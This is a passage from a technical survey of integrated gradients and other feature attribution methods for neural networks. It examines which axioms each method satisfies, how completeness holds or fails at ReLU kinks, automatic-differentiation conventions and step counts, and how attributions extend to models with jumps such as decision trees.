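Implementation invariance needs only the premise that an attribution describes how the output depends on the input. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) defends the axiom in these terms, arguing that without it, attributions may encode unimportant aspects of a model's structure instead of its decision surface. The axiom does not need the broader assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) says researchers often make when they compare explanations.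 If "reasoning process" means the internal computation, f and g are a counterexample to that assumption.

Even if a network's internals matter, DeepLIFT and LRP may not reveal them. A user can't tell from the attributions (2, −1) for g what halving a hidden unit would do. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) argues that gradient-based methods generally fail to capture conflicts between features within a network. This limits their use for studying mechanisms. Any method that gives only one number per input feature can convey little of this information. Attributing the output to hidden units, which a later section covers, is a more direct approach.

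### Completeness

For a smooth F, the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x') by the chain rule, as the first section showed. Sundararajan and colleagues present this axiom as a sanity check that the accounting is comprehensive. They consider it especially desirable when people use the output as a number, as in a model that sets insurance premiums from credit data. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add that it gives meaning to the size and sign of each attribution. An attribution of −0.5 means the feature lowered the output by half a unit.

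Completeness also provides a check on the computation, which approximates the integral with a sum over points. Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to compare the sum of the attributions with the change in output and to add points if the two do not match. They found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the approximation within 5% of the integral, and they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network.

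DeepLIFT's developers designed it to satisfy completeness, and it does so as long as the network does not multiply signals by each other. Recurrent networks such as LSTMs, which process text word by word, do multiply them. Ancona and colleagues give the example ReLU(x1 − 1) · ReLU(x2), whose output rises from 0 to 1 between (0, 0) and (2, 1). With ordinary derivatives at the product, DeepLIFT gives 1 to each feature, for a total of 2. Integrated gradients gives ¾ to x1 and ¼ to x2, for a total of 1. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT was otherwise a good and faster approximation of integrated gradients, but that it failed to give meaningful results on a recurrent network that multiplies signals.

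Completeness is limited because it constrains only the sum of all the attributions. Ancona and colleagues define a stronger requirement, Sensitivity-n, under which the attributions of any group of n features must add up to the drop in output when those features are set to zero. They prove that none of the methods they studied, including integrated gradients, satisfies it for every n unless the model behaves linearly. In the first section's example, x1²·x2 at (2, 3), removing either feature or both lowers the output by 12, so the two attributions would each have to equal 12 and also add up to 12, which is impossible. Completeness is the part of Sensitivity-n that a method can meet for nonlinear models. The section on what the axioms say about an explanation discusses whether attributions should add up to the total at all.

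### Dummy

The dummy axiom requires a feature to get zero attribution if F does not depend on it. Sundararajan and colleagues call this axiom sensitivity(b) and describe it as the natural complement of sensitivity(a). Integrated gradients satisfies it because the partial derivative with respect to such a feature is zero everywhere, so its average is zero.

Methods that break implementation invariance can break dummy too, because a network may use a feature in ways that cancel out. Consider a network that computes

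x3 + f(3·x1, x2) − g(3·x1, x2)

Since f and g are equivalent, this function equals x3. At the input (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives (0, 0, 1). DeepLIFT, and LRP with no relevance assigned to the biases, give (−0.5, 0.5, 1). Deconvolution and guided backpropagation fail on a simpler function, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), where a separate unit computes each term. This function is always zero, but for a positive x both methods pass on the positive signal, block the negative one and give x an attribution of 1.

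Dummy gives zero attribution to a feature the model does not use, even if that feature is correlated with one it does use. Suppose income and postcode are correlated in the data, and a model uses only income. Postcode then helps predict the model's output but gets no credit, and some users may want it to get some. The reply is that the correlation is a fact about the data, while an attribution is about the model. A user who wants to know whether a model uses postcode needs an answer of zero when it does not.

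### Linearity

Linearity requires the attributions of aF + bG to be a times those of F plus b times those of G. Sundararajan and colleagues want attributions to preserve any linear structure in a network. For example, if a model's output is the average of several networks' outputs, its attributions should be the average of those networks' attributions. Integrated gradients satisfies the axiom because differentiation and integration are both linear.

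Saliency maps, an early method that displays the absolute value of the gradient, violate linearity. Multiplying the output by −1 should reverse the sign of every attribution, but it leaves the map unchanged. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation also violate linearity, because at a positive x they give 1 for ReLU(x) but 0 instead of −1 for −ReLU(x).

Linearity does not cover the last step of most classifiers, which uses a nonlinear function to turn scores into probabilities. Suppose the score is z = 3·x1 + 4·x2² and the probability is σ(z). At the input (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the integrated gradients for the score are 3 and 4, so x2 ranks first. For the probability they are about 0.30 and 0.20, so x1 ranks first. The order changes because x2 has most of its effect on the score late in the path from the baseline to the input, when the probability is already close to 1. The two rankings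 do not contradict each other, because the attributions divide up different quantities, but a user has to decide which output to explain before applying the method.

### Symmetry preservation

Two features are symmetric if swapping them never changes the output, as with x1 and x2 in σ(x1 + x2). Symmetry preservation requires two such features to get equal attributions whenever they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. They play the same role in the function, so there is no reason to attribute more to one than to the other.

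The proof uses the straight line. The two features start at the same value and end at the same value, so they are equal at every point between. Swapping them leaves each of these points unchanged, so the slopes in the two directions are equal there. Both features also move the same distance, so their attributions are equal. The routes along the edges of the square fail this axiom because they gave (0, 1) and (1, 0) for x1·x2, which is symmetric. DeepLIFT and the version of LRP that leaves out biases fail it on the x3 network above, where x1 and x2 are interchangeable because neither has any effect. Both features equal 1, but they get attributions of −0.5 and 0.5.

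Trained networks rarely have exactly interchangeable features, and an image classifier probably has no two interchangeable pixels. The axiom still constrains the method, because the same formula must apply to every function, and a path that favours x1 in a symmetric function will favour it in others as well. A later section examines the 2017 paper's claim that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry.

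### The verdicts and later versions of the methods

The table shows which axioms each method satisfies. The entries for integrated gradients are for smooth functions.

| Method | Sensitivity(a) | Implementation invariance | Completeness | Dummy | Linearity | Symmetry preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Gradient times input | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
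| Deconvolution, guided backpropagation | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| DeepLIFT (original rule) | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| LRP, biases take no share | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| LRP, biases take a share, ReLU networks only | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

DeepLIFT satisfies sensitivity(a) and completeness only in networks that do not multiply signals. For DeepLIFT and LRP, "yes" under linearity refers to two networks joined by a linear output unit. For LRP, the joint output must also be nonzero.

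DeepLIFT's developers added a second rule, RevealCancel, in 2017. It separates the positive and negative contributions to a unit and credits each with the average of its effects when added first and when added second. In the final unit of g, the contributions are 2 and −1. The positive one raises the output by 2 when added first and by 1 when added second, so it is credited with 1.5. The negative one is credited with −0.5. The rule gives the same result for f, so the 2017 counterexample does not work against it.

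RevealCancel can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. For ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) at (2, 1), with a zero baseline, it attributes 4/3 to x1 and 2/3 to x2. An equivalent network first computes u = x1 + 2·x2 and v = x2, and then ReLU(u − v − 1). In that network, u contributes 4 and v contributes −1 to the ReLU's input, and RevealCancel attributes 1.25 to x1 and 0.75 to x2.

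Newer LRP rules include LRP-γ, which gives extra weight to positive contributions. With γ = 1 and no share for the biases, it gives (1.2, −0.2) for f and about (1.33, −0.33) for g, so the gap is narrower. As γ grows, both results approach (1, 0), but only because the negative contribution of x2 disappears. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) notes that the rule that ignores negative contributions is not implementation invariant either.

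Another remedy is to change the network instead of the rule. Many image classifiers contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale and shift the signals. Because the amounts are fixed after training, one can merge such a layer into a neighbouring linear layer without changing the function. Pahde and colleagues, who call this canonization, extended it to more complicated architectures and compared explanations before and after. They found it generally beneficial, though how much it helped depended on which aspect of quality they measured. Merging linear layers would also remove the discrepancy in the RevealCancel example. It does not help with f and g, because a ReLU separates the two places where the networks subtract 1. Canonization therefore removes some common causes of disagreement between equivalent networks but does not make LRP implementation invariant.

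The excluded methods also differ in ways unrelated to the axioms. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) reports a test that replaces the trained weights of a network's later layers with random ones. If an explanation hardly changes, it cannot reflect what those layers had learned. LRP, deconvolution, guided backpropagation and several related methods failed the test. DeepLIFT was the only modified backpropagation method tested that passed.

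## Completeness on networks with kinks

The proof of completeness so far covers only smooth functions. Most networks have kinks, caused by ReLUs and by max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in a group. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed in 2017 that completeness still holds if F is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. "Almost everywhere" means everywhere outside a set of measure zero, which has no length, area or volume, depending on the dimension. In a footnote they added that the partial derivatives may be discontinuous only on such a set, and that networks built from sigmoids, ReLUs and pooling meet the condition.

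Networks with kinks are differentiable almost everywhere, but this does not guarantee completeness. Lerma and Lucas showed this in 2021 with a function that rises although its slope is zero almost everywhere. They also pointed out that a path can run along a kink for its whole length, where the partial derivatives do not exist.

### The Cantor staircase

Cantor's staircase is a function of one variable that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. It is flat at ½ on the middle third of the interval. It is also flat on the middle third of each of the two remaining pieces, at ¼ on the left and ¾ on the right. This leaves four pieces, and the construction repeats on each of them without end.

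| Stage | Total length of the flat parts | Average slope on the remaining pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.556 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.704 | 3.375 |
| 10 | 0.983 | 57.7 |

In the limit, the flat parts have a total length of 1, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. The whole rise takes place on a set of measure zero, which contributes nothing to an integral. The function is still continuous, because the steps between neighbouring flat parts become arbitrarily small. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, integrated gradients multiplies the distance 1 by an average slope of 0 and gets 0. The output has changed by 1, so completeness fails. Sensitivity(a) fails too, because the only feature has changed the output but gets an attribution of 0.

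No practical network computes this function. A ReLU network with one input has finitely many kinks and rises only where its slope is positive. The example shows that the 2017 proof needs a stronger assumption, but it does not show that completeness fails for ordinary networks.

### The corrected theorem

Lerma and Lucas proved completeness under two conditions:

- F is Lipschitz, meaning that for some constant K, the outputs at any two points differ by at most K times the distance between the points.
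- F is differentiable at almost every point of the path.

The Lipschitz condition limits how steep F can be. ReLU networks satisfy it because each layer's weights stretch distances by at most a fixed factor, and ReLU and max do not stretch them at all. The average slopes in the table grow without limit, so the staircase violates the condition.

For the straight line, the proof has four steps:

1. Let h(t) = F(x' + t(x − x')) be the output at time t on the line, and let D be the distance from x' to x. Between times s and t the point moves a distance of D·|t − s|, so h changes by at most K·D·|t − s|. Hence h is Lipschitz too.
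2. A Lipschitz function of one variable has a slope at almost every t, and the integral of its slope equals its total change. The integral of h'(t) from 0 to 1 is therefore h(1) − h(0), which is F(x) − F(x').
3. Wherever F is differentiable on the line, the chain rule expresses h'(t) as the same sum over the features as for a smooth F. By the condition on the path, this holds for almost every t.
4. Integrating this sum term by term gives IG_1 + … + IG_n, which therefore equals F(x) − F(x').

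The staircase fails at step 2. It has a slope at almost every point, but the integral of that slope does not equal its total change. The Lipschitz condition is sufficient for completeness but not necessary. The function √x is not Lipschitz, because it is infinitely steep at 0, but its integrated gradients attribution from 0 to 1 is 1, as completeness requires.

### Paths that run along a kink

The condition on the path is not redundant, even though every Lipschitz function is differentiable almost everywhere by Rademacher's theorem. A line has no area in the plane and no volume in space, so such a function can still have a kink at every point of a particular line.

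This happens for F = max(x1, x2) between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the example on which the Aumann–Shapley formula had already failed in 1984. At a point (t, t), raising x1 raises the maximum at rate 1, but lowering x1 leaves it unchanged because x2 still equals t. The partial derivative with respect to x1 therefore does not exist, and the same is true for x2. The output along the path is h(t) = t, so steps 1 and 2 of the proof work, but step 3 requires the missing partial derivatives. Without them, the integrals in the formula are undefined.

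The existence of partial derivatives is not enough for completeness either. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn define integrated gradients whenever the partial derivatives exist at almost every point of the path, and they state completeness for all such cases. The median of three features is a counterexample. It is Lipschitz, and a network can compute it with max operations and weighted sums. On the straight path from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), every point has the form (t, t, t), and moving any one feature leaves the median at t because the other two still equal t. All three partial derivatives are therefore zero, and integrated gradients gives (0, 0, 0), even though the median rises from 0 to 1. Lerma and Lucas's condition excludes this case because differentiability requires a single linear function to approximate F in every direction, including along the diagonal.

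Paths like these are rare in a mathematical sense. Lundstrom and colleagues proved in 2022 that if a network's layers consist of ReLU, max and analytic functions (functions that equal their Taylor series near every point), its kinks have measure zero in the input space. The proof proceeds layer by layer. A max can create a kink only where the two quantities it compares are equal. If their difference is analytic on a region, it is either zero throughout the region, so the max creates no kink there, or zero only on a set of measure zero.

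For a fixed baseline, the straight line from the baseline to the input runs along a kink only for a measure-zero set of inputs. If this happened for a set of inputs with positive volume, the kinks on those lines would fill a positive volume too, which is impossible because the network's kinks have zero volume.

Real inputs are not random points, however, and photographs often contain areas of uniform colour. Suppose that the baseline is black and that the network applies the same small filter at every position, as image classifiers usually do. All the pixels in a uniform area brighten together along the line, so at each t the filter gives the same value throughout the area's interior. If the next layer is max pooling, it compares tied values along the entire path, as max(x1, x2) does on the diagonal.

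### Smoothing the kinks

One way to handle a kink is to round it off and then make the rounding smaller and smaller. The softplus function does this for ReLU:

s_α(z) = ln(1 + exp(αz)) / α

The softplus function, ln(1 + e^(αz))/α, differs from ReLU by at most ln(2)/α, with the largest gap at z = 0. Its slope is the sigmoid σ(αz), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, more steeply as α grows.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved in 2025 that if softplus replaces every ReLU in a network, the output converges to that of the original network as the softplus parameter α grows. The integrated gradients also converge, provided that at almost every point on the path, the original network is smooth and the gradients of the softplus versions converge to its gradient. Both conditions hold everywhere in the input space except on a set of measure zero.

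The function max(x1, x2) can be written as ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2. With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0.9), x1 is larger than x2 at every point on the path after the start, so integrated gradients attributes 1 to x1 and 0 to x2. If softplus with sharpness α replaces the ReLU, the attribution to x1 is about 0.62 for α = 10, 0.93 for α = 100 and 0.993 for α = 1,000.

On the diagonal, x1 − x2 is always zero, and softplus has slope ½ at zero for every α. The whole function therefore has slope ½ in x1 and 1 − ½ = ½ in x2, so the attributions are (½, ½), although the original formula is undefined. Haimanko's replacement formula for cost functions with kinks gives the same split.

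Defining integrated gradients on a kink as this limit would violate implementation invariance, because the limit depends on how the network computes the maximum. Applying ReLU twice has the same effect as applying it once, so ReLU(ReLU(x1 − x2)) + x2 is also max(x1, x2). On the diagonal, the inner softplus outputs ln(2)/α, where the outer one has slope σ(ln 2) = ⅔. Multiplying this by the inner slope of ½ gives ⅓, so the attributions are (⅓, ⅔) for every α. The problem does not affect the 2025 theorem, because its condition excludes this path.

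### What software computes at a kink

Software obtains gradients by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to the individual operations of a program. It has to use some number for the slope of ReLU at zero, and the library TensorFlow uses 0. Bolte and Pauwels (2020), in *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning*, showed that the result then depends on the program. ReLU(−t) + t equals ReLU(t) for every t, but TensorFlow gives it a slope of 1 at t = 0. The difference between the two expressions,

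zero(t) = ReLU(−t) + t − ReLU(t),

is 0 for every t, yet TensorFlow gives it a slope of 1 at t = 0.

An error at one point of a path has no effect on an integral, but an error at every point does. Consider the program

ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1) + x2

The first two terms always add up to x1 − x2, so the program computes x1, a function with no kinks. From (0, 0) to (1, 1) the correct attributions are (1, 0). But on the diagonal both ReLUs receive an input of zero, and the software assigns them a slope of 0. Only the last term contributes to the gradient, which is (0, 1) at every point on the path, so the method attributes the entire change to x2.

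The attributions still add up to 1, so they pass a completeness check. Dummy fails because x2 receives attribution even though the function does not depend on it. Implementation invariance fails because a program that returns x1 directly computes the same function but gets (1, 0). The error can be arbitrarily large. The program x1 − r·zero(x1 − x2) computes x1 for any number r, but on the diagonal automatic differentiation gives it attributions of (1 − r, r), which are (−4, 5) when r = 5.

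The following table compares five programs on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

| Program | Function | Exact attributions | Automatic differentiation with ReLU'(0) = 0 | Softplus limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2 | max(x1, x2) | undefined | (0, 1) | (½, ½) |
| ReLU(x2 − x1) + x1 | max(x1, x2) | undefined | (1, 0) | (½, ½) |
| ReLU(ReLU(x1 − x2)) + x2 | max(x1, x2) | undefined | (0, 1) | (⅓, ⅔) |
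| ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1) + x2 | x1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| ReLU(ReLU(x1 − x2)) − ReLU(x2 − x1) + x2 | x1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (5/6, 1/6) |

The attributions in the first three rows of the automatic differentiation column also violate symmetry preservation. This axiom is especially easy to violate because, whenever it applies, the two features are equal all along the straight line, which is where max has its kinks.

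### Why the sum is still right

Bolte and Pauwels proved that integrating the result of automatic differentiation along a straight line always gives the correct change in the function's value. Their proof covers continuous functions that a program computes by choosing between finitely many formulas built from arithmetic, exponentials and logarithms. These include networks with ReLU, max and sigmoid units.

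The proof divides the line into finitely many stretches so that the program uses a single formula on each. Automatic differentiation computes the gradient of that formula. The formula is smooth, so the fundamental theorem of calculus gives the correct change over each stretch, and the changes add up to the total.

This also explains the wrong split. On the diagonal, a program that returns 0 from both ReLUs is using the formula x2, which equals x1 there but not beside the diagonal. The attributions (0, 1) are correct for x2, and checking completeness cannot distinguish the two formulas because completeness depends only on values along the path. Sensitivity(a) also holds, because its proof needs only completeness and the factor x_i − x'_i.

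For the median, the software can satisfy completeness even where the exact formula does not. If the program breaks ties by selecting one of the three features, automatic differentiation gives that feature a slope of 1, and the attributions have the correct sum.

An earlier paper, *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning* (Bolte and Pauwels, 2019), gives a more general theory. It assigns each point a set of vectors that can stand in for the gradient. The assignment is a conservative field if its integral around every closed loop is zero, whichever vectors one picks from the sets, and if it meets technical conditions that keep the sets bounded and closed. Conservative fields obey a strong form of the chain rule. Along any path, at almost every t, every vector in the set gives the correct rate of change of the output.

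For max(x1, x2), one conservative field contains all the vectors (λ, 1 − λ) with λ between 0 and 1 at each point of the diagonal x1 = x2. Moving along the diagonal changes both features at the same rate, so each of these vectors gives the same rate of change in the output, λ + (1 − λ) = 1. The change in output therefore determines the sum of the attributions but not λ, which sets how they are split between the features. In software, λ depends on the convention for ReLU'(0), or on the shape of the softplus curve if softplus replaces ReLU.

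Bolte and Pauwels also proved that a conservative field equals the ordinary gradient almost everywhere, so automatic differentiation gives wrong gradients only on a measure-zero set of inputs. Every Lipschitz function that can be described by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities has a conservative field, including ReLU networks, but a typical Lipschitz function has none. Completeness in software therefore depends on networks having a much simpler structure than the Lipschitz condition requires.

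One could restore the dummy axiom by allowing only limits of gradients at nearby points, and averages of those limits. These make up the Clarke subdifferential, the smallest conservative field whose values are convex sets. For the programs that compute x1, every nearby gradient is (1, 0), so (1, 0) is the only value allowed on the diagonal. But the Clarke subdifferential is generally hard to compute from a program, as Bolte and Pauwels explain.

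A test that takes less work is to add a small random number to each feature of the input and compute the attributions again. The new line almost certainly leaves the diagonal, so the programs for x1 give nearly (1, 0). The programs for max(x1, x2) give nearly (1, 0) or (0, 1), depending on which feature is larger after the change, which shows that the original split was arbitrary.

Kinks also matter more on a computer than in theory, because rounding makes exact zeros and ties more common. In *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021) varied the value of ReLU'(0) in several networks, including the image classifiers VGG and ResNet. With the usual 32-bit numbers, this changed the results of backpropagation considerably about half of the time. They studied training, so their results don't show how often attributions go wrong. But integrated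 gradients relies on the same backward pass, so one cannot assume that its computations avoid the kinks.

### Approximating the integral

Software also replaces the integral with an average over finitely many points. Sundararajan and colleagues divided the line into m equal steps and evaluated the gradient at the end of each step, at t = 1/m, 2/m, …, 1. One can also evaluate it at the midpoint of each step. The table gives the sum of the attributions for two functions from earlier sections, computed with ten steps.

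| Function and path | Exact sum | Ten endpoints | Ten midpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x), from 0 to 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| x1²·x2, from (0, 0) to (2, 3) | 12 | 13.86 | 11.97 |

In the first row, the endpoints are 0.2, 0.4, …, 2. The slope is 1 at the four points below x = 1 and 0 at the five points above it. The point x = 1 is on the kink, where software with ReLU'(0) = 0 returns a slope of 0. The average slope is therefore 0.4, and multiplying by the distance 2 gives 0.8. With ReLU'(0) = 1 the result would be 1. The convention at the kink shifts the result by 20% because that point makes up one tenth of the average, although a single point has no weight in an integral.

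The midpoints are 0.1, 0.3, …, 1.9. Five lie below the kink and five above, which gives exactly 1. This is partly luck, because the kink falls on the boundary between two steps. With eleven steps, one midpoint falls on the kink and the result is about 0.91. In a ReLU network the gradient is constant between kinks, so only steps that contain a kink cause errors, and a path that crosses many kinks needs more steps.

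Midpoints have a more reliable advantage for smooth functions. Doubling the number of steps roughly halves the error with endpoints but cuts it to about a quarter with midpoints. In the second row, the slopes increase along the path, so each endpoint has the largest slope in its step and the sum is too high. It takes 31 endpoint steps to bring this error below 5%.

In 2022 Lundstrom and colleagues repeated the 2017 recommendation of 20 to 300 steps. But a fixed number of steps cannot suit every network, because the error also depends on the choice of points and how the gradient varies along the path.

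The completeness check can also miss large numerical errors. For F = x1² − x2², with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the exact attributions are (1, −1). Approximating the integral with ten steps, using the gradient at the end of each, gives (1.1, −1.1), and a single step gives (2, −2). All three pairs add up to 0, the correct change in output, so the check passes even with one step. Doubling the number of steps and seeing whether the individual attributions change is more informative. This detects errors that cancel in the sum, but not the wrong split on a kink, which is the same for any number of steps.

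### Sensitivity to small changes in the input

Near a path that runs along a kink, even exact attributions can be unstable. Lundstrom and colleagues illustrated this in 2022 with F = |x1 − x2| and baseline (0, 0). The inputs (1, 1.005) and (1, 0.995) are 0.01 apart, and the output is 0.005 at both. Along the path to (1, 1.005), x2 is larger, so F equals x2 − x1 and the attributions are (−1, 1.005). Along the path to (1, 0.995), x1 is larger and the attributions are (1, −0.995). (The paper prints the two attributions to x1 with their signs reversed.) The attribution to x1 changes by 2, and would still do so if the inputs were a millionth apart, so the attributions are not a Lipschitz function of the input, although F is.

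The jump occurs because the baseline lies on the kink, so a slight turn of the path moves all of it from one side to the other. If the baseline is (0.5, 0), the path to an input near (1, 1) stays on the same side of the diagonal for all or nearly all of its length. Moving the input across the diagonal then moves only a short final stretch of the path to the other side, so the attributions change gradually.

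A zero baseline lies on the kink of every first-layer ReLU that has no bias. In a network with no biases, like those Hesse and colleagues use to compute integrated gradients in one step, the straight path from zero to an input stays on the same side of each kink. The attributions therefore equal gradient times input, and they can jump wherever the gradient does.

For a function whose gradient is itself Lipschitz, Lundstrom and colleagues proved that such jumps cannot happen. Suppose feature i ranges from a_i to b_i, its partial derivative never exceeds M in absolute value, and the gradient has Lipschitz constant L. If the input moves by a distance d, the attribution of feature i changes by at most

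(M + |b_i − a_i| · L/2) · d

The first term covers the change in the factor x_i − x'_i, which multiplies an average slope of at most M. The second covers the change in the average slope. At time t the old and new paths are t·d apart, so their slopes differ by at most L·t·d, and this bound averages L·d/2 over the path. The factor x_i − x'_i, whose size is at most |b_i − a_i|, multiplies this difference.

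For F = x1·x2 with both features between 0 and 1, M and L are both 1, so the bound is 1.5 times d. With a zero baseline, the attribution of x1 is x1·x2/2, which changes by at most about 0.71 times d.

The bound applies to |x1 − x2| if we write the function as ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) and replace each ReLU with softplus. With features between 0 and 1, the bound is (1 + α/2)·d, or 6d for α = 10 and 51d for α = 100. A larger α brings the smoothed function closer to the original but also allows the attributions to change more steeply near the diagonal.

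## Models with jumps, discrete inputs and the Shapley value

At a jump, unlike at a kink, the output itself changes abruptly. A simple case is the step function

F(x1, x2) = 1 if x1 + x2 ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise

with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The output jumps from 0 to 1 as the straight path passes (½, ½). The function is flat on either side, so both slopes are zero at every other point of the path, and a single point has no weight in an integral. Integrated gradients therefore gives (0, 0), although the output has changed by 1. The corrected completeness theorem does not cover this case, because a function with a jump is not Lipschitz.

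Sensitivity(a) fails along with completeness. Between (0, 0.5) and (1, 0.5) only x1 changes, and the output goes from 0 to 1, but x1 gets an attribution of zero. The other four axioms of 2017 hold trivially, because every attribution is zero. A dummy feature gets zero, interchangeable features get equal attributions, equivalent models get equal attributions, and the attributions of two models add up to those of their sum. A method that assigned zero to every feature of every model would also satisfy these four, since only completeness and sensitivity(a) ever require a nonzero attribution.

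A decision tree tests conditions such as whether income is at least $40,000 and returns a fixed number for each combination of results, so its output is flat between thresholds and can change only by jumping at them. The same is true of random forests and gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many trees. Sundararajan and Najmi say that integrated gradients does not apply to tree ensembles for this reason. This exclusion matters in practice because gradient-boosted trees tend to outperform neural networks on large or irregular tables of data, according to recent comparisons that Li, Yu and Low (2026) cite in *TreeGrad-Ranker*.

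Some neural networks contain jumps. A hard threshold unit outputs only 0 or 1, and an argmax layer outputs the position of the largest score, which changes only when another score becomes the largest. Features that act through such a layer lose their credit, while other features may keep theirs. Consider a model that returns x1 if x2 ≥ 0.5 and 0 otherwise. From (0, 0) to (1, 1), the slope in x1 is 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second half, so integrated gradients gives (½, 0). This result omits half of the change in output, though it looks more plausible than a row of zeros. The completeness check reveals the gap. Adding more steps would close it if numerical error were the cause, but here it does not.

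### Sharing a jump by smoothing

One can replace the step by a steep S-shaped curve, compute the attributions, and then make the curve steeper. For a threshold on a weighted sum, w1·x1 + … + wn·xn ≥ c, the smooth version is

σ(α(w1·x1 + … + wn·xn − c))

By the chain rule, the slope in direction i is w_i times a factor that is the same for all features. The attributions are therefore proportional to w_i·(x_i − x'_i), the weight times the displacement, for every α. As α grows, their total approaches the size of the jump. In this limit, the threshold on x1 + x2 gives attributions of (½, ½), and a threshold on 2·x1 + x2, at 1.5 for example, gives (⅔, ⅓).

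The shares can become very large when the weights have opposite signs. For the threshold x1 − 0.9·x2 ≥ 0.05, also between (0, 0) and (1, 1), x1 raises the weighted sum by 1 and x2 lowers it by 0.9. The net change is only 0.1, so the formula multiplies both contributions by ten to match the jump of 1, which gives x1 a share of 10 and x2 a share of −9. Shares become large whenever the path runs nearly parallel to the plane where the jump occurs.

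The rule also depends on smoothing the step evenly along that plane. Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019) point out in *Generalized Integrated Gradients* that other sequences of continuous functions approach the same step and lead to different shares. A tree, for example, splits on one feature at a time, so it can follow the slanted line x1 + x2 = 1 only with a staircase of horizontal and vertical edges. With small enough stairs, the tree agrees with the original step function outside a thin strip. But the straight path crosses the staircase at a single place. If it crosses a vertical edge, the threshold there is on x1, and smoothing that edge gives x1 all the credit. If the staircase is shifted by half a stair, the path crosses a horizontal edge and x2 gets all the credit. Shrinking the stairs doesn't move either result towards (½, ½).

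### Generalized Integrated Gradients

Merrill and colleagues worked at ZestFinance, a company that built models for lenders. US lenders have to explain each decision that a model makes, and these models often combined trees with neural networks and then converted the score into a rank among applicants. Generalized Integrated Gradients handles such mixtures as follows:

1. It lists the points at which the straight path crosses a threshold.
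2. Between these points, it integrates the gradient as usual.
3. At each crossing, it credits the whole jump to the feature on which the model has that threshold.
4. If the path crosses several thresholds at the same point, it evaluates the model in each of the cells that meet there and divides the jump by Shapley's formula.

For the model that returns x1 if x2 ≥ 0.5, the second step gives ½ to x1. The third step gives x2 the jump of ½ at the midpoint of the path, so the attributions are (½, ½) and completeness holds.

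When a rule requires two conditions, all the attribution goes to the input whose threshold the path crosses last. Take "x1 ≥ 0.5 and x2 ≥ 0.5" with input (1, 0.8) and a zero baseline. At t = 0.5, x1 reaches its threshold, but x2 is only 0.4, so the output stays at 0. At t = 0.625, x2 reaches its threshold and the output jumps to 1, so x2 gets all the attribution. If the rule used "or" instead of "and", x1 would get it all, because the output would jump at the first crossing.

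At the input (1, 1), the path crosses both thresholds at once and the Shapley formula gives (½, ½). Smoothing alone does not determine the split. A product of two identical S-curves, σ(α(x1 − 0.5)) · σ(α(x2 − 0.5)), also gives (½, ½). But if the curve for x2 is shifted right by 1/α, the attributions approach about (0.34, 0.66) as α grows, even though the shift vanishes and the product still approaches the same rule. The equal split therefore needs a symmetry axiom. Simultaneous crossings are rare in practice, at most a few in a thousand crossings in the models that Merrill and colleagues studied.

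Merrill and colleagues state that, for models that jump only at thresholds on single features, their method is the only one that satisfies an extended list of axioms. One added axiom requires the attributions to depend only on the model's behaviour close to the path, and another requires them to change sign when the baseline and the input are swapped. The proof does not cover slanted thresholds such as x1 + x2 ≥ 1, and it relies on the uniqueness of integrated gradients for smooth functions, which a later section examines.

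*An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (Ward, Kamkar and Budzik, 2020), a later paper by three of the method's developers, describes an algorithm for trees. The algorithm starts with the whole path at the root, splits it wherever it crosses a threshold, and sends each piece down its own branch. When every piece has reached a leaf, the algorithm has an ordered list of the crossing points, the features responsible and the outputs in between. In the worst case it visits every leaf once.

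Economists had already extended the Aumann–Shapley formula to games with jumps. *The Shapley value in the non differentiable case* (1988) gives a version of the diagonal formula for a wide class of games. These include majority games, where the outcome jumps once a coalition has enough votes, and glove markets, where the value of a set of gloves is the number of complete pairs, or the minimum of the left and right glove counts.

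### Functions of yes-or-no inputs

A model with binary inputs is undefined at the points between the baseline and the input. Let F be the logical AND of two features, which is 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). F is undefined at (½, ½), so it has no gradient there. Applying integrated gradients requires extending F from the four corners to the whole square, which can be done in infinitely many ways.

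| Extension of AND | Integrated gradients from (0, 0) to (1, 1) |
|---|---|
| x1·x2 | (½, ½) |
| x1·x2² | (⅓, ⅔) |
| ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) | (½, ½) |
| ReLU(x1 + 2·x2 − 2) | (⅓, ⅔) |
| min(x1, x2) | undefined, because the kink lies along the path |

In the second row, the slopes on the diagonal are t² and 2t², which average ⅓ and ⅔. More generally, the extension x1^a · x2^b gives shares in the ratio a to b, so any split can be produced by choosing a and b.

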